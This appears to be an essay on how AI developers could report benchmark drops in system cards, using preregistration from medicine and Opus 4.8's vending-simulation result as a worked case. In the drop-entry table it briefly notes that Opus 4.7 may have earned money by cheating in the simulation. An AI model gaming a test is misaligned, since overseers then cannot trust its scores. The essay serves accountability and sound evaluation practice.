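| Evaluation Cards | Did anyone test another version without reporting it? | A public website covers 5,816 models, without needing developers to take part |
| Hazard-Aware System Card | Which hazards did each version fix? | Its creators, at Red Hat, have published a schema, but no major developer appears to use it |
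| STREAM | Can outsiders judge this chemical or biological test? | Researchers have used it to assess reports, but no major developer appears to have committed to it |
| NIST draft and network guide | Did both versions face the same scoring? | Government institutes support them, and their use is voluntary |

Researchers have used STREAM more than developers have. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with the standard, but those reports came out before it, so they can't show whether anyone follows it.

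The NIST draft has the most official support. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's guide in July. But official support doesn't mean that developers have changed their system cards, and NIST had not listed a final version of its own guide in its news by early December.

New reporting forms tend to fail because filling them in takes work. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have rarely adopted forms like these, and Mamirov and colleagues warn that a completely new standard would add to the many that already exist. Staufer and colleagues let developers put their information in an existing system card. It makes sense to report drops there too, because the people who need to find them already read the card.

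### Naming the tests in advance

Selective reporting is also a long-standing problem in medical research. A trial of a heart drug can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes, and one of them may improve by chance. Researchers are therefore expected to register their main outcomes publicly before they enrol the first patient. Readers can then compare the published paper with the plan to see whether the researchers emphasised a different outcome.

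An AI developer could likewise publish a plan before testing its final model, listing each benchmark and its version, the predecessor, the effort levels and the number of runs. Reuel and colleagues also suggest recording the expected result, which could reveal a problem that a comparison with the predecessor would not show. If a developer expected a gain of ten points and got none, something may have gone wrong even though the score did not fall.

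Developers may not want to reveal an unreleased model's tests. Reuel and colleagues mention that a developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash of its test plan, which is a short code computed from the plan's text. When the developer releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and check that the text hasn't changed. But a hash doesn't prove that the developer wrote the plan before seeing the scores. A developer could also publish hashes of several plans and later reveal only the most convenient plan, unless an outside registry counted the hashes.

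Almost nobody seems to do any of this for AI benchmarks. The field for a link to an advance plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' collection. That field is new, so the collection may be missing some existing plans.

### Accounting for every planned test

A plan helps only if readers can see what happened to each item in it. Under CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, researchers should give results for each planned outcome and explain any changes to the plan. Under PRISMA, a similar guideline for reviews of published studies, reviewers should list every outcome they looked for. If they did not collect all the matching results, they must explain how they chose which to collect. Reuel and colleagues completed the PRISMA checklist for their review of the 52 papers.

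Under the proposed standard, a system card would have one row for each planned benchmark, with a score, a note that the test failed to run, or the reason the developer dropped it. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on all 33 benchmarks for which OpenAI published both scores. The added rows would show readers whether OpenAI had planned more than those 33 comparisons.

The previous model's card could serve as a basic plan for the new one, which would either include each earlier benchmark or explain its absence. This needs no registry or secrecy, and any reader could check it. It could be slightly unfair to the new model, though. If the developer had picked benchmarks on which the old model happened to score well, some of those scores would be lucky, and an equally good new model would tend to score lower. Rerunning the old model would remove most of this bias.

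### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Death and heart attacks remain useful outcomes throughout a ten-year clinical trial, but an AI benchmark can become obsolete in a few months. ARC-AGI-3, for example, went from very hard to almost solved between July and September 2026. Readers would soon learn very little about progress from a plan that fixed the same benchmarks for years.

Old benchmarks are still useful for finding drops. A test on which every recent model scores 99% can't show much improvement, but a new model that scored 90% on it would clearly have a problem. Developers could keep a few old tests that cost little to run, as programmers keep old tests to check that an update has not broken anything.

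Timing is also harder than in a trial, which has a clear start, because a developer tests many snapshots of a model during training and has usually seen many scores before it chooses the final version. A practical plan would therefore apply only to the final round of tests. The developer could revise it freely until that round began, and would then record every addition and removal with a date and a reason.

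Medicine also enforces registration more strongly. Many journals refuse to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance, while AI developers publish their own cards, with no journal to refuse them. Even in medicine, researchers sometimes switch outcomes after registering them, and registration mainly makes the switch easier to notice.

### A minimal entry for a drop

A developer would write an entry only when a drop was large enough to need explaining. The entry's six fields cover what a reader needs to judge the drop. The table fills them in for Opus 4.8's vending result, using Anthropic's card and Andon Labs' findings.

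| Field | Entry for Opus 4.8 | Did the card supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test and version | Vending-Bench 2, in Andon Labs' own harness | Yes |
| Both results under the same settings | At max effort, $10,937 for Opus 4.7 and $2,992 for Opus 4.8. At high effort, $7,971 and $5,787 | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Probably five runs per model at each setting; range between runs unknown | No |
| Suspected cause and evidence | (1) Anthropic removed training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. The model then lost more money to scams and paid higher prices, but nobody has tested it with the training restored. (2) At max effort, long reasoning filled the model's memory. The harness had to shorten the history more than twice as often as at high effort | First cause only, without an experiment |
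| Effect on the risk assessment | Catastrophic risk probably unchanged. Greater risk of fraud for customers whose agents pay unfamiliar suppliers. A link to weaker resistance to prompt injection is possible but untested | Partly. The card says that the model is easier to scam |
| What remains unknown | How much each cause contributed, how much Opus 4.7 earned by cheating, and whether the simulation charged for reasoning | No |

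Anthropic's card gave two of the six fields in full and two in part, which is more than cards give for most drops. The number of runs and the range of balances would have been the easiest missing details to add, because whoever ran the test must have had them.

Stating uncertainty is also one of the least controversial requests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all tests. In AI 800-3, NIST applies a more advanced statistical method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks and finds that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely. For five runs of a business simulation, listing the five balances would be enough.

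In the field for the suspected cause, developers should state how strong the evidence is, and they should be able to write "unknown". Otherwise the form will encourage confident guesses.

Entries also need dates, because explanations can change. For example, Anthropic could have added Andon Labs' memory explanation in a dated revision. One sentence in the executive summary, giving the page number, would have led readers to the full entry.

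A detailed entry could help fraudsters, but developers can leave out the details that would help them most. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend describing the general weakness publicly and sharing the exact method of attack only with trusted people. Here, the developer would say that the model is easier to defraud but would not print the emails that fooled it.

### A rule for retired benchmarks

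When a developer replaces a benchmark, it should run the new model and its predecessor once on both the old and new tests and report all four scores, or say why it did not. Anthropic published three of the four for Finance Agent.

| Version of Finance Agent | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 63.4% | Not published |
| New | 51.5% | 53.9% |

The missing score would show whether Opus 4.8 was also ahead on the old tasks. Some of those tasks may be closer to a customer's work than the harder ones are.

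The rule would help more with the two groups of monitoring tests that OpenAI plans to leave out of its cards until it repairs them. If OpenAI ran both the faulty and the repaired versions on the same two models, readers could see how much of GPT-5.4's low score came from the fault.

A developer that retires a benchmark without replacing it should publish one last score for the new model. There are good reasons not to, such as leaked answers, broken tasks or an owner who no longer runs the test. Near-perfect scores are a weaker reason. OpenAI gave that reason for retiring two prompt-injection tests, but a final run on Astra would have shown whether the new model did worse on them than its predecessor.

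Some old tests will be too expensive to run in full. The developer could then run a random sample of the tasks, chosen before seeing any results, and state that the score comes from a sample. The International Network considers it an open question whether using cheaper versions of tests is good practice. Sampling seems acceptable here because a rough comparison is better than none, although a small sample would detect only large drops.

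### What it would cost

Most of the work for an entry is finding the cause. The entry itself is about 150 words long, and false alarms would add only about one entry per card. If an investigation would take too long, the developer can list the cause as unknown.

Software could do much of the routine work. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose generating cards automatically as a developer builds a product, and blocking a release if the card lacks certain information. The same check could compare every score with the previous model's and hold the release until someone writes an entry for each large drop. Mamirov and colleagues recommend publishing 20 to 30 core fields in a format that programs can read, which would let customers search for drops without reading through a 300-page PDF.

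Computing costs matter mainly for long agentic tests. Running the vending test five more times on an older model would produce roughly 300 to 500 million tokens. Anthropic already had results for both models, so a full entry would have needed no new runs. A small developer would find the cost harder to justify, but it could run only cheap tests and say so.

### How developers could game it

ISED warns that overly rigid templates can encourage gaming. A developer could fill in every field and still mislead readers, for instance by planning only tests it expected the new model to do well on, or by comparing the model with a weak predecessor. Using the previous system card as the default test plan would prevent most of this, because the developer would have to explain each benchmark it removed.

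Fewer runs mean wider error bars in the uncertainty field, so a developer that tested each model only once or twice could dismiss almost any drop as noise. The entry should therefore state the number of runs, and the developer should have to explain very large drops however wide the error bars are.

If the list of public benchmarks were fixed, developers could also train on similar questions and keep those scores high while the model became worse at other work. To address this, ISED proposes keeping a large part of each test secret and comparing the model's scores on the secret and public parts. It suggests that impartial outside organisations should hold the secret questions.

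### The case for outside testers

Outside testers have less reason than developers to hide a drop, but they currently check very few results. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks in their collection had scores from only one party. Among 181 groups of results with scores from several organisations, 51.9% contained differences above their 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may be noise, but they are common enough that a developer's score should not be the only one.

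The gap is largest for the kind of test on which Opus 4.8 did badly. Results that come only from the developer are most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

Governments have started to build some of this capacity. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that a new NIST programme will grade models on data that only NIST holds. The programme will begin with large models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will therefore not soon show whether an agent has become worse at negotiating with suppliers.

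Outside testers can't fully explain a drop on their own. Andon Labs could find the memory problem in the vending case, but only Anthropic knew about the removed training. Outside testers may also depend on a developer for access or money, and ISED asks them to disclose such relationships.

It would make sense to divide the work between the developer and an outside tester. The developer would publish the plan, account for every test and explain what it had changed in training. The outside tester would repeat the tests with large drops, along with a random sample of the others in case the developer's errors had hidden a drop. For this, the developer would have to keep the old model available and unchanged for at least a few months after releasing the new one.
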